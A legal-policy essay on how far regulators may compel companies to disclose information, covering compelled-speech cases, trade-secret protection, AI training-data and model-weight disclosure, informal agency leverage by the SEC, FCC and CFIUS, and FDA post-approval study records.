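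*NIFLA* left room for compelled disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own services. Most reports to regulators are much closer to that than to the clinics' notice. A reporting requirement is more open to challenge when the company must give its opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report to the state's attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about it. The attorney general would then publish the reports. The court applied *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and held that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

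A year later, the same court upheld Oregon's requirement that drug manufacturers report their costs, revenues and profits, and give a narrative account of all the major factors behind a price increase. Judge Koh treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned particular products on the market. In her view, a company reporting why it raised a price was stating a historical fact, and was free to add its own explanation and reject any suggestion that it was to blame. She applied *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose.

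Koh also thought it less intrusive for a state to collect reports and publish them itself than to make a company recite the information to its customers. She warned that a presumption of strict scrutiny for reports would threaten routine filings, such as the tax form on which charities describe their activities. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report pricing strategy and struck it down, though he accepted several of the purely numerical items.

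The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. In June 2026 it invited the federal government's views on PhRMA's petition. In *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, Morgan (2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75 percent of cases in which it requests those views. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, wants the Court to reverse, and Morgan likens the harm from Oregon's law to corporate espionage. That comparison fits poorly with Oregon's record of publishing no claimed trade secrets. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a company facing penalties can't easily tell when it has described "all" the factors behind a price.

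In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The decision fits a rough pattern in which courts seem more comfortable with measurements of what a company does than with judgments about wider effects or the future.

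A reporting requirement can be unconstitutional even if the agency keeps the reports confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, and said it would keep them private. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it burdened freedom of association and the state had made little use of the lists. The decision protects donors, not trade secrets, but it is relevant to an agency that collects information it never reads.

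### AI disclosure in the courts

The first big test for AI companies is California's law requiring developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. It also alleged viewpoint discrimination, because the law exempts some security and military models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

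In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling on property was limited to the complaint "as pled", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), so a company that identified particular secrets and showed how disclosure would harm it might do better. It would, however, have to describe those secrets convincingly without revealing them.

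xAI appealed. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and brought up the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. California's law is a direct order to publish, not an approval condition. If the order is constitutional, though, a licensing agency with the right statutory authority could probably require the same summary as a condition.

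### What protects information after a company submits it

Applicants often worry less about the agency seeing their information than about competitors getting it from the agency. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 permits but does not require the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

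Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing workforce reports that the company had to file as a federal contractor. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Freedom of Information Act gave Chrysler no right to stop the release. The Trade Secrets Act might forbid it, but a company can't sue under that Act because it is a criminal statute. Chrysler could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, on the ground that an agency acts unlawfully if it discloses what the Trade Secrets Act protects.

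The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that are "authorized by law". A Labor Department regulation permitted the release, but the Court held that the regulation did not provide that authorization. This was because Congress had not been thinking about trade secrets when it passed the statutes behind the regulation, and the department had not taken public comments before issuing it.

The Coastal Office, which has only a permit power, might persuade a court that it has an implied power to see Calder's records, but it would have a much harder time showing that Congress has given it the authority it needs to publish the trade secrets in them. That limit reassures applicants and helps the office, because a demand for records is easier to defend when the law forbids the agency to disclose the secrets.

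The Supreme Court broadened Exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops received from the federal food stamp programme. For decades, courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement by six votes to three. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so an applicant is safer with one in writing.

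Westinghouse's case shows how an agency can do this. The Atomic Energy Act expressly required reactor licensees to agree to supply technical data, for use only in protecting national security and public health and safety. Under the NRC's rule, a company could mark a document as confidential and explain why in a sworn statement. The NRC asked whether the company had kept the information private and how badly disclosure would hurt it, then weighed that harm against the public's interest in knowing the basis for a decision. If the NRC decided to publish, it had to give at least thirty days' notice, during which the company could go to court.

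The company could also take the document back, but the NRC would then ignore it in deciding the application, so an applicant that withdrew its best evidence might not get its licence. The only exception was information that became the basis of a general rule, which the NRC would publish and not return. Westinghouse called this an unconstitutional condition on its right to take part in rulemaking. Gibbons answered that due process gives a company a chance to be heard, but not in secret, because others must be able to challenge the evidence.

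Gibbons also held that the NRC's rule was the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. Two years later, *Chrysler* set a stricter test. The licensing half of the rule probably still meets it, because Congress had specifically addressed the use of licensees' data. The rulemaking half rested on a general power to make rules, so it now looks less secure.

Other agencies may want the data too. Read literally, the Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures inside the government. Judge Walter Stapleton observed in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979) that no court seemed to have held otherwise, although several Attorneys General had suggested otherwise. Eight energy companies in that case complained that antitrust officials had shaped an energy survey for their own purposes. Under the paperwork statute then in force, an agency could share company data fairly freely unless it had declared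 the data confidential when collecting it. Even then, it could share the data with an agency entitled to compel the same information. The first agency's secrecy rules bound the officials who received the data, and the current Paperwork Reduction Act keeps that protection. An applicant that fears a second agency more than the first should therefore settle the terms of sharing before it submits anything.

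### Model weights

A licensing agency might want an AI developer's model weights, training methods and safety test results. The unpublished weights of a leading model are plainly a trade secret. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a single leak could destroy most of the secret's value.

An agency that took a copy of a model's weights, tested them and kept them safe would have a reasonable defence to a property claim under *Monsanto*, if the test concerned dangers that the approval was meant to control. The company would still have its model and its lead over competitors. Publishing the weights, or giving them to a rival or a government contractor with its own AI business, would be much closer to a taking. The agency also has to explain why it needs a copy when it could test the model on the company's computers. This justification matters more for weights than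 for a document, because a theft from the agency would do as much damage as a deliberate release.

Speech law probably protects a model's weights less than its other parts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, start from *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The courts treated the program's source code as speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher argue that engineers likewise read, discuss and refine training and inference algorithms (the code that builds a model and the code that runs it), so the First Amendment likely covers those algorithms. But nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and weights instruct a machine rather than a person, much like object code (the version of a program that a computer executes).

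The comparison with object code is weaker than it looks because the Ninth Circuit expressly left the status of object code undecided and later withdrew its opinion. Mark and Scher also set out the best argument against their own view. Engineers can separate a skyscraper's lift shafts from its decoration, but a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts may be impossible to separate. A court might also extend users' right to receive information to what a model writes.

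Whether model weights count as speech may not decide many cases. Courts have split on whether software is speech, but Mark and Scher find that courts have still tended to uphold the rules at issue, because the government had a strong enough interest in what the software did. Their analysis also mainly concerns stopping a company from releasing a model. Requiring the company to show the weights to an inspector does not restrict publication or force it to express a message, so even a court that regarded weights as speech might treat the demand as an ordinary request for records.

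The question matters more if the agency can block a release until it gets the information it wants. Requiring a licence to speak is a *prior restraint*, a restriction that applies before publication, and courts distrust those. Mark and Scher expect an approval requirement for AI models to survive in court if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Placing that burden on the government would stop an agency from refusing approval just because information was missing.

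Mark and Scher note that the safeguards do not apply if a court considers the scheme content-neutral. In 1990, three Supreme Court justices would have excused a city from the burden when it licensed sexually oriented businesses without judging individual films or books. Safety tests are harder to treat as content-neutral, because checking whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon means looking at what it writes. Mark and Scher think such tests could pass even strict scrutiny, but concede that some courts may find the danger of losing control of an AI system too abstract. Critics could also argue that training a model to pass a safety test may change what it says on unrelated subjects.

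### Training methods and safety tests

Training methods are the hardest of the three to obtain without a dispute. They are valuable secrets because a competitor could apply a good description of a method to its own next model, so disclosure hurts the company even if its weights never leak. On Mark and Scher's view, some training methods are also speech. Pesticide law is a useful precedent because when Congress allowed disclosure of safety data in 1978, it generally kept manufacturing processes confidential.

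An agency that wants to know about training methods should therefore tie each question to a hazard and promise only as much confidentiality as it can deliver. It could ask whether the developer trained a model on data about dangerous pathogens, or penalised the model for revealing its reasoning. If it asked for the full training method, the developer could object that most of it has nothing to do with safety. Under the speech cases, it is also safer to ask what the company did than to ask it to explain its views on AI risk.

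Safety test results most closely resemble the data in *Monsanto*. They describe the hazards of the product the company wants permission to sell, and a regulator can often use them without learning how the company built the model. Results may still contain secrets, such as an unpublished method of attack, and publishing such a method could endanger the public as well as the company. The agency can publish only a summary if the law lets it withhold the details.

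The wording of the demand matters too. "How often did the model complete this test?" asks for a measurement, and a court that follows *Stolfi* should have little difficulty with it. A demand that the company declare whether its model spreads disinformation, and define the term, looks a lot like the report that California lost in *X Corp.*

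## Informal requests, accepted conditions and who can sue

A limit on demands for information does little for a company unless someone can get a court to enforce it. Calder Fish can challenge a refused permit, but if an official phones to ask for its disease records, it has no order to show a judge and perhaps no record of the request. It may also not want to sue, because the Coastal Office will decide its next application.

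Parrillo (2025) studied how often companies make that choice in *Why Do Some U.S. Industries Sue Their Regulator Routinely While Others Hardly Ever Do?*, searching court dockets from 2013 to 2021 for industry challenges to every major federal health and safety regulator. The industries included drugmakers, airlines, nuclear plants, coal mines and trucking companies. Lawsuits were few and marginal where companies both expected the regulator to keep making decisions about them indefinitely and had commercial interests that matched its mission, usually because the regulator protected their own customers. For example, an airline gains when passengers trust the safety regulator and looks bad if it fights that regulator. Calder should be somewhat more willing to sue than an airline, since its regulator is protecting wild fish rather than Calder's customers.

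### The SEC and the date of a share sale

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other securities, can issue subpoenas and has other express information powers, but its staff also get a great deal of information without using them. Rose (2026), in *Suing the SEC*, traces this to the agency's control over timing, which let it invent a review process "without statutory foundation".

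A company that wants to sell securities to the public must file a long disclosure document, called a registration statement, and can't sell until the statement takes effect. By law that happens automatically after 20 days. But the company can put a notice on the front page, called a delaying amendment, that postpones the date until the SEC grants a request to bring it forward, according to the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers with Certain Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). Companies want to choose the day they go to market, and Rose calls the 20-day route untenable for them. While the company waits, SEC staff send written comments, and the company answers them and revises the statement. Once it has resolved every comment, the company can ask the staff to let the sale proceed (lawyers call this *acceleration*), according to the SEC's *Filing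 Review Process*.

The SEC hasn't ordered anything. A company could ignore the comments, drop the delaying amendment and wait out the 20 days. To stop the sale, the SEC would then have to hold a formal proceeding, and a court could review the result.

Much of this leverage comes from a rule about prices, as became clear during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. A company that relies on the 20 days normally has to put its price in the filing and hope the market doesn't move. With few staff at work to approve filings, the SEC let companies leave the price out even if their statements took effect automatically, as Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance Related to Removal of Delaying Amendment* (2025) reports. That made it much more practical to sell without the staff's agreement.

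Comments about unclear or missing disclosure are close to the statute's purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the SEC may refuse acceleration if, for example, a company hasn't made a genuine effort to write a readable prospectus. But the staff also used acceleration to change how companies behaved. They refused it to certain investment funds that planned to put more than 15 percent of their assets into private funds, unless the investment funds sold only to wealthy or otherwise qualified investors who put in at least $25,000. Rose notes that this requirement appeared in no statute, rule or published guidance. Funds learned of it from the staff during review.

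The SEC also refused acceleration to companies whose charters required shareholders to arbitrate claims rather than sue, although it had no authority to ban such clauses. Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* calls the practice opaque and points out that the agency never made it formal policy. The SEC dropped both practices in 2025, under new leadership. On arbitration, it reasoned that "the public interest" covers only matters within its authority, much as the Fifth Circuit had when it struck down the FCC's Form 395-B.

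The SEC publishes its comment letters and the replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. Later applicants can see what the staff asked for, though the company that got the letter has usually sold its shares before the letter is published.

### "Voluntary" commitments to the FCC

Merging communications companies need the FCC's permission to transfer their licences, and the FCC uses that request to judge the whole merger. The Justice Department has to go to court to block a merger, whereas the FCC can withhold permission for the transfers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020). The companies talk to the agency in private and then file a letter offering commitments. The FCC writes these into its approval, which makes them enforceable.

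Some commitments require a company to disclose information. When AT&T bought DirecTV in 2015, it had to give the FCC its normally private agreements on exchanging internet traffic with other networks, along with regular reports on network performance.

Other conditions have little to do with the licences. In May 2025 Verizon told the FCC that it would end its diversity programmes, and the agency approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier the next day. The FCC obtained this promise about one company's employment policies through a merger in the same month that it lost the Form 395-B case, and with it the power to ask a whole industry for employment figures.

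In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to receive complaints of bias in CBS's news. The ombudsman reports to the company's president, so the FCC doesn't automatically see the complaints. But the promise, which runs into 2027, makes the company collect them in a form that an official could later request.

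A post on Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, criticises the FCC for "regulation by condition" and argues that if a duty is worth imposing, the agency should consider a rule for the whole industry. Justice Stevens had made a similar point about bank capital in *First Lincolnwood*.

### Foreign buyers who chose to file

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. Until 2018 the law generally didn't require anyone to tell CFIUS about a purchase, but many buyers did because clearance was valuable to them.

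Since 1988 the President has been able to block or undo a foreign takeover on national security grounds. A buyer could remove that risk by filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and getting clearance, which held unless the buyer had misled the committee or seriously broken a promise to it. Otherwise the risk lasted as long as the buyer owned the company. The filing had to describe the deal, the people behind the buyer, and the American company's products and government contracts. If the parties didn't answer a follow-up question within three business days, the committee could reject the filing and leave them unprotected. It could also fall back on subpoenas under the Defense Production Act.

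Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first filing with CFIUS. The sites were in and around airspace used by the US Navy. Ralls filed after the purchase, and President Obama ordered it to sell. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls gave up its due process protection by buying without clearance.

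Voluntary filing mostly attracts cautious buyers, and a buyer that expected a refusal might well choose not to file. In the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, Congress made filing compulsory for some purchases involving critical technology and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. A buyer that fails to file can be fined as much as the value of the deal. Congress also let the committee suspend a deal during its review and told it to look for unreported deals. In 2024 the Treasury widened the range of questions the committee may ask about unreported deals and raised several maximum fines from $250,000 to $5 million.

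### Arm-twisting and its defence

The legal scholar Lars Noah named the general practice in a 1997 article, *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority*. He used "arm-twisting" to mean threatening a penalty, or the loss of a benefit, to make a company "volunteer" something the agency couldn't order. The agency avoids the limits Congress set, and the company's consent keeps the matter out of court. *Governance by the Backdoor* (Noah 2014) adds that arm-twisting does harm even when the FDA asks for something it could have ordered with more effort, because the agency skips the procedural checks that Congress, the White House and the courts have imposed.

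In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended the use of informal warnings in rapidly changing industries. When the facts are unclear and still changing, a binding rule may lock in a bad guess for years, while doing nothing leaves the public without any say. Wu thought a warning could be better than either, but found informal methods much harder to justify in mature industries.

One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman told internet providers to let customers use the applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) objects that courts later found the FCC had no authority to make rules of that kind. Brito also thinks Wu offers a false choice, since an agency that lacks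 facts can investigate.

Brito's point about investigating applies well to the FCC but less well to the Coastal Office, which can't compel anyone to answer questions. The Office can hold a workshop, but companies will share only what they want it to know. Wu's argument is also stronger for questions than for orders about conduct, because asking for facts doesn't commit an agency to a rule based on guesswork. Today his argument would apply most naturally to something like government access to AI models before release.

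Wu's argument does little to support the SEC, because companies have registered share offerings since the 1930s. The better defence of comment letters is that staff can ask each company about gaps in its own disclosure and everyone can eventually read the exchange. Noah's criticism fits the fund and arbitration practices very well but hardly applies to a request to explain a confusing paragraph.

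The FCC's record is mixed. Broadband was changing quickly in 2015, and AT&T's reports gave the FCC an easy way to learn about it before writing a rule, which is roughly what Wu had in mind. A promise to end diversity programmes doesn't resolve uncertainty about a technology, so Noah's argument is stronger there.

Wu's defence fits CFIUS reasonably well, since security risks change with technology and with buyers. Noah's complaint about missing authority is weaker against CFIUS because Congress has expressly authorised it to negotiate agreements to reduce risk. His complaint about missing checks still applies, since the committee works in secret and the statute bars courts from reviewing the President's findings.

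### Getting a decision that a court will review

Under the APA, a company can generally sue only over *final* agency action. According to the Congressional Research Service, this requirement is meant to stop courts from interfering in decisions that agencies are still making. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its action must settle rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

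Informal requests often fail both parts. In *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), telemarketers challenged a letter in which FTC staff withdrew earlier advice and said the rules on recorded messages applied to their calls. The D.C. Circuit refused to hear the case because the letter gave the staff's view, not the commission's. Even serious practical harm may not be enough. The Administrative Conference describes a dispute over a government press release in which the court accepted that the refusal to correct the release had practical consequences for the man concerned, but found no legal ones.

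The Fifth Circuit has been more willing to allow review. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), staff at the futures regulator withdrew a *no-action letter* that had allowed a political prediction market to operate. In such a letter, staff say they won't recommend enforcement if a company does what it has described. The court treated the withdrawal as final, which Rose contrasts with the usual view that these letters escape review. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* notes that the letters often depend on the company continuing to meet conditions. A company that loses a written permission seems better placed to sue than one still hoping to get it.

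Calder can try to turn the phone call into something a court will review. It could ask the official to put the request in writing and name the law behind it, then ask for a decision on its application. A refusal would be final action, and if the office never decides, Calder can sue over the delay.

### Whether accepting a condition gives up the objection

A company that accepts a condition usually can't keep the approval and challenge the condition. Under the FCC's rules, an applicant that gets a grant with conditions it didn't request has 30 days to reject the grant in writing. If it does, the FCC cancels the approval and sets the application for a hearing. Few merging companies could keep their financing in place through that process. A challenge is even harder if the companies offered the condition themselves. Cooley's *DC Circuit Casts Doubt on FCC's Authority to Impose Merger Conditions*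 (2020) observes that merging companies typically can't challenge conditions that the FCC describes as voluntary.

The rule isn't universal. The railroad in the 1931 case had issued its securities under the commission's approval, and the Supreme Court still struck down the condition on fees. A company that plans to object should do so before the agency decides and repeat the objection when it accepts. It should not write the condition into its own offer letter.

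### The customers who sued

Others may be able to sue over conditions when the company that accepted them can't or won't. Charter, Time Warner Cable and Bright House wanted to merge into an internet provider with about nineteen million subscribers. In May 2016 the FCC approved the licence transfers with six conditions, which filled 24 pages and included reporting duties. Ajit Pai, a commissioner who voted against the deal, complained that the companies had settled the terms privately with the chairman's office. The companies accepted the conditions and merged that month.

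The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, and four customers asked the FCC to remove four of the conditions. The law gave the agency 90 days to answer, but it took more than two years, replying one week before a court was due to hear CEI's suit over the delay. In a four-page reply, the FCC (2018) rejected the request on procedural grounds, partly because CEI had commented on the merger without objecting to these conditions.

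CEI and the customers then took the case to the D.C. Circuit. The FCC argued that customers who had filed no comments couldn't sue, but the court rejected this argument because others had raised the same objections and the agency had considered them. Standing was the harder question. Anyone who sues in federal court must show an injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling would probably cure. The court examined standing separately for each condition.

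| Condition | Could customers challenge it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No charging services such as Netflix for connections, for seven years | Yes | The lost income probably raised customers' bills |
| No data caps or charges based on data use, for seven years | No | The companies had rarely charged that way before |
| A $14.99 plan for at least 525,000 poor households | Yes | Other customers were probably paying for it, and the company would probably shrink it if it could |
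| Network access for two million more customer locations | No | The company had already built much of the network and couldn't get the money back |

Three of the customers showed that their monthly bills rose soon after the merger, one from $51 to $71. An economist linked the increases to the conditions in a statement. The FCC pointed out that the company had itself proposed a discounted plan. The court replied that the required plan went much further and that, with a $100 billion merger at stake, one might wonder whether such commitments were really voluntary.

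The FCC had argued only that the customers couldn't sue, perhaps because Pai was by then its chairman. The court held that they could challenge two of the conditions, and struck those two down because the FCC had not defended them. Judge David Sentelle dissented because he thought nobody had standing.

The majority called the objections to the FCC's authority "troubling". It noted that the agency had put conditions on wireless licences that had no conceivable relevance to cable internet, and it repeated *Nollan*'s comparison of unrelated conditions to extortion. But it expressly left those questions open. The decision is good authority on who can sue but much weaker on what the FCC may demand, especially since a future FCC would probably defend its conditions.

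A customer would also find it harder to challenge a reporting duty, because reports cost a large company little and wouldn't raise anyone's bill by a traceable amount. People whose own secrets are in the files have a more promising claim. If Calder agreed to hand over its laboratory's unpublished test methods, the laboratory could show an injury of its own, and Calder's consent wouldn't necessarily bind it.

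### When pressure becomes coercion

The plaintiff in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) was also a third party. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Vullo also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the risks of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and other insurers cut ties with the NRA.

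The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten a company with government action to punish or suppress somebody's speech. To tell a threat from persuasion, courts look at the official's words and tone, their power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA did not get damages from Vullo, because an appeals court held in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

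*Vullo* requires an attempt to punish or suppress speech, and the Coastal Office wants Calder's disease records to protect wild fish. Its phone call does not seem to meet that requirement, though it might look coercive by several of those measures because the office has power over Calder and Calder knows it. Calder could still object that no law authorises the demand, or that a particular question compels speech, but those are separate claims with their own tests.

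The principle can cover a demand for data if an official makes it to punish speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for a media watchdog's records, because the demand was probably retaliation for the watchdog's reporting on the platform X.

Broadcasters have a stronger basis for suing than Calder because their licences concern speech. The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff* argues that they can challenge the FCC's broad discretion without waiting for it to carry out a threat. It relies on *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a mayor's almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper boxes without first applying for a permit. The Court reasoned that such discretion can lead speakers to censor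 themselves. A fish farmer who hands over disease records to stay on good terms with the office has no comparable way to sue early.

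## What approvals have yielded in practice: drugs and new chemicals

Court decisions about what an agency may demand rarely record what it gets, but two US agencies have left fairly good records of that. Until 2007, when Congress let it require many more studies, the FDA relied mainly on promises that drug companies made while they waited for approval. The EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979 under a statute that did not make companies test them first, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2016. Both agencies already had some limited information powers.

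### Studies promised before approval

Companies test a new drug on fairly few people, so rare side effects may not appear until many more people take it. The FDA therefore often wants more studies after a drug goes on sale. Before 2007 it could require them only in special cases, such as when it had postponed studies in children. Otherwise it asked the company to do them, usually before approving the drug. The company agreed in writing, and the FDA listed the promise in its approval letter.

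The fullest count of these promises is *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. It covers 2,353 commitments on drugs that the FDA approved in fiscal years 1990 to 2004. The FDA requested 91 percent of them and required the other 9 percent. The share of approved applications with at least one commitment rose from 26 percent in 1990 to 71 percent in 2004.

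The FDA had little trouble getting companies to agree to do studies. The auditors attributed this to its leverage over applicants eager for approval. After approval, the FDA could not penalise a company for failing to carry out a study it had merely promised. Its staff could write letters and make phone calls, which often but not always worked.

A 1997 law required companies to report each year on their unfinished studies but gave the FDA no way to enforce this. Of the 336 reports due in fiscal 2004, companies never sent 27, and another 92 contained nothing about the unfinished studies. The FDA checked only 65 of the remaining 217, and its database had a start date for just 6 percent of the study commitments. Auditors could analyse 145 studies from that year, but could tell whether companies had finished on time for only 18 of them. Three of those were on time or early, and the other 15 were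 about five months late on average.

The official figures looked better than this, but they counted a study as delayed only if it had fallen behind its original schedule. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Commitment Studies* (2007) lists 1,259 open commitments for drugs other than biological products in September 2006. Companies had not begun 71 percent of them, 15 percent were under way and on schedule, companies had submitted final reports on 11 percent, and only 3 percent were delayed. The FDA's database had a planned completion date for only about a fifth of the commitments that the inspector general examined, and a company could leave a study without a schedule untouched for years without it being counted as delayed.

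In 2007 Congress told the FDA to review every study that was still open. The FDA's drug centre had a backlog of 1,553 studies, most of which companies had presumably promised rather than been required to do. The first review found that companies had already submitted final reports on 565 of them but the FDA had not yet closed the files, so part of the backlog was due to the FDA.

By December 2024, according to the FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, companies had fulfilled 1,119 of the studies, or 72 percent. The FDA had released companies from another 406, for instance because a study was no longer feasible or useful, and 28 were still open. This was slow, but better than one might expect, since the FDA mostly couldn't enforce the companies' promises. Drug companies expect to need more approvals, which gives them a reason to keep their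 promises. The FDA's duty to report to Congress on these studies every year probably helped too.

### After the FDA could require studies

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 lets the FDA require a company to study a serious risk of its drug that is known or that existing data suggest. The FDA can require the study when it approves the drug, or later if new safety information emerges. A company that falls behind on the study without good cause risks a fine, and the FDA may treat its drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

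The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016) counts 1,256 required drug studies from fiscal 2008 to 2014. The FDA imposed 657 of these under the new power, or about 94 a year. Between 1990 and 2004 it had obtained about 142 a year by asking. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the FDA kept collecting voluntary commitments after 2007, which the 2016 report left out. Still, the FDA doesn't seem to have needed the new power to get companies to agree to studies, though it did need it to make them finish and to demand a study once a drug was already on sale.

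By the end of fiscal 2014, companies had fulfilled 23 percent of the 1,256 requirements and were late on 7 percent. About a third of the studies had not begun and were not yet due to. Companies fulfilled 108 requirements in 2014, and the FDA demanded action based on 58 of them, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

The FDA rarely used its new penalties. The audit found one warning letter, which the FDA sent to a company in February 2012 after seven messages over almost two years. The company then dealt with the violations. This single case is weak evidence that a credible threat can work without a fine.

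More recent figures seem to favour promises over requirements. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows studies according to the year in which the FDA set them. This is how the studies from fiscal 2018 stood in September 2024:

| Status | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
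| Released by the FDA | 20% | 13% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Not yet due to start, on schedule, or awaiting FDA review | 21% | 8% |

The studies that the FDA requires differ in kind from those it leaves to agreement, so comparing the two groups does not show that asking works better than ordering. Required studies include those in children, which often have to wait for more data from adults and made up 252 of the 489 required studies that were behind schedule in September 2024. The studies left to agreement may also be easier to do.

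Comparing the years before and after 2007 is harder still. The backlog figures leave out every promise that companies kept before the law passed, so they overrepresent slow studies. Those studies have also had at least seventeen years to finish, while the 2018 group has had about six. The FDA warns against comparing the share of studies on schedule from year to year, because the set of open studies keeps changing.

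The FDA's records were also poor. *Drug Safety* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA could not readily tell when it had requested or required each study. The FDA therefore couldn't easily compare completion rates before and after a change in the law. When the FDA checked about 1,400 studies, its staff had to update or correct the status of 500.

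Even perfect records could show whether companies finish their studies and how long they take, but not how much the power to require studies contributed. The 2007 Act also introduced penalties and the annual backlog review, and it renewed the fees drug companies pay towards the FDA's work, with more money for safety. An agency hoping for new powers should record now when it asks for each piece of information and when the answer is due, because without those records nobody will be able to tell later whether the powers helped.

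### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions on indirect evidence of benefit. For example, it might approve a cancer drug because the drug shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In return, the company must run a follow-up trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA could enforce this condition even before 2007, because it could withdraw the drug if the company did not pursue the trial diligently.

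The FDA found it very hard to withdraw a drug that patients were taking. In 1996 it approved midodrine for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. By August 2010 nobody had confirmed the benefit, and the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug. This penalty would have hurt patients, who had done nothing wrong. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the agency said that midodrine would stay available while the studies went ahead.

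In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its follow-up trial under way before approval, when the company has most to lose by refusing. Companies must now report on the trial's progress about every 180 days. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing these drugs and made neglecting the trial a violation of the drug statute in itself.

By the FDA's count, 19 of the 113 open follow-up trials (17 percent) were behind schedule in September 2024. The share was 25 percent for studies under the 2007 power and 41 percent for studies in children. It is too early to credit the 2022 law with the lower rate for follow-up trials, because many of them are recent and have had little time to fall behind.

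### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice had to include any test results the company had, but the company did not have to run tests. As with drugs before 1962, the company could go ahead if the regulator did nothing within the review period, which for chemicals was the 90 days.

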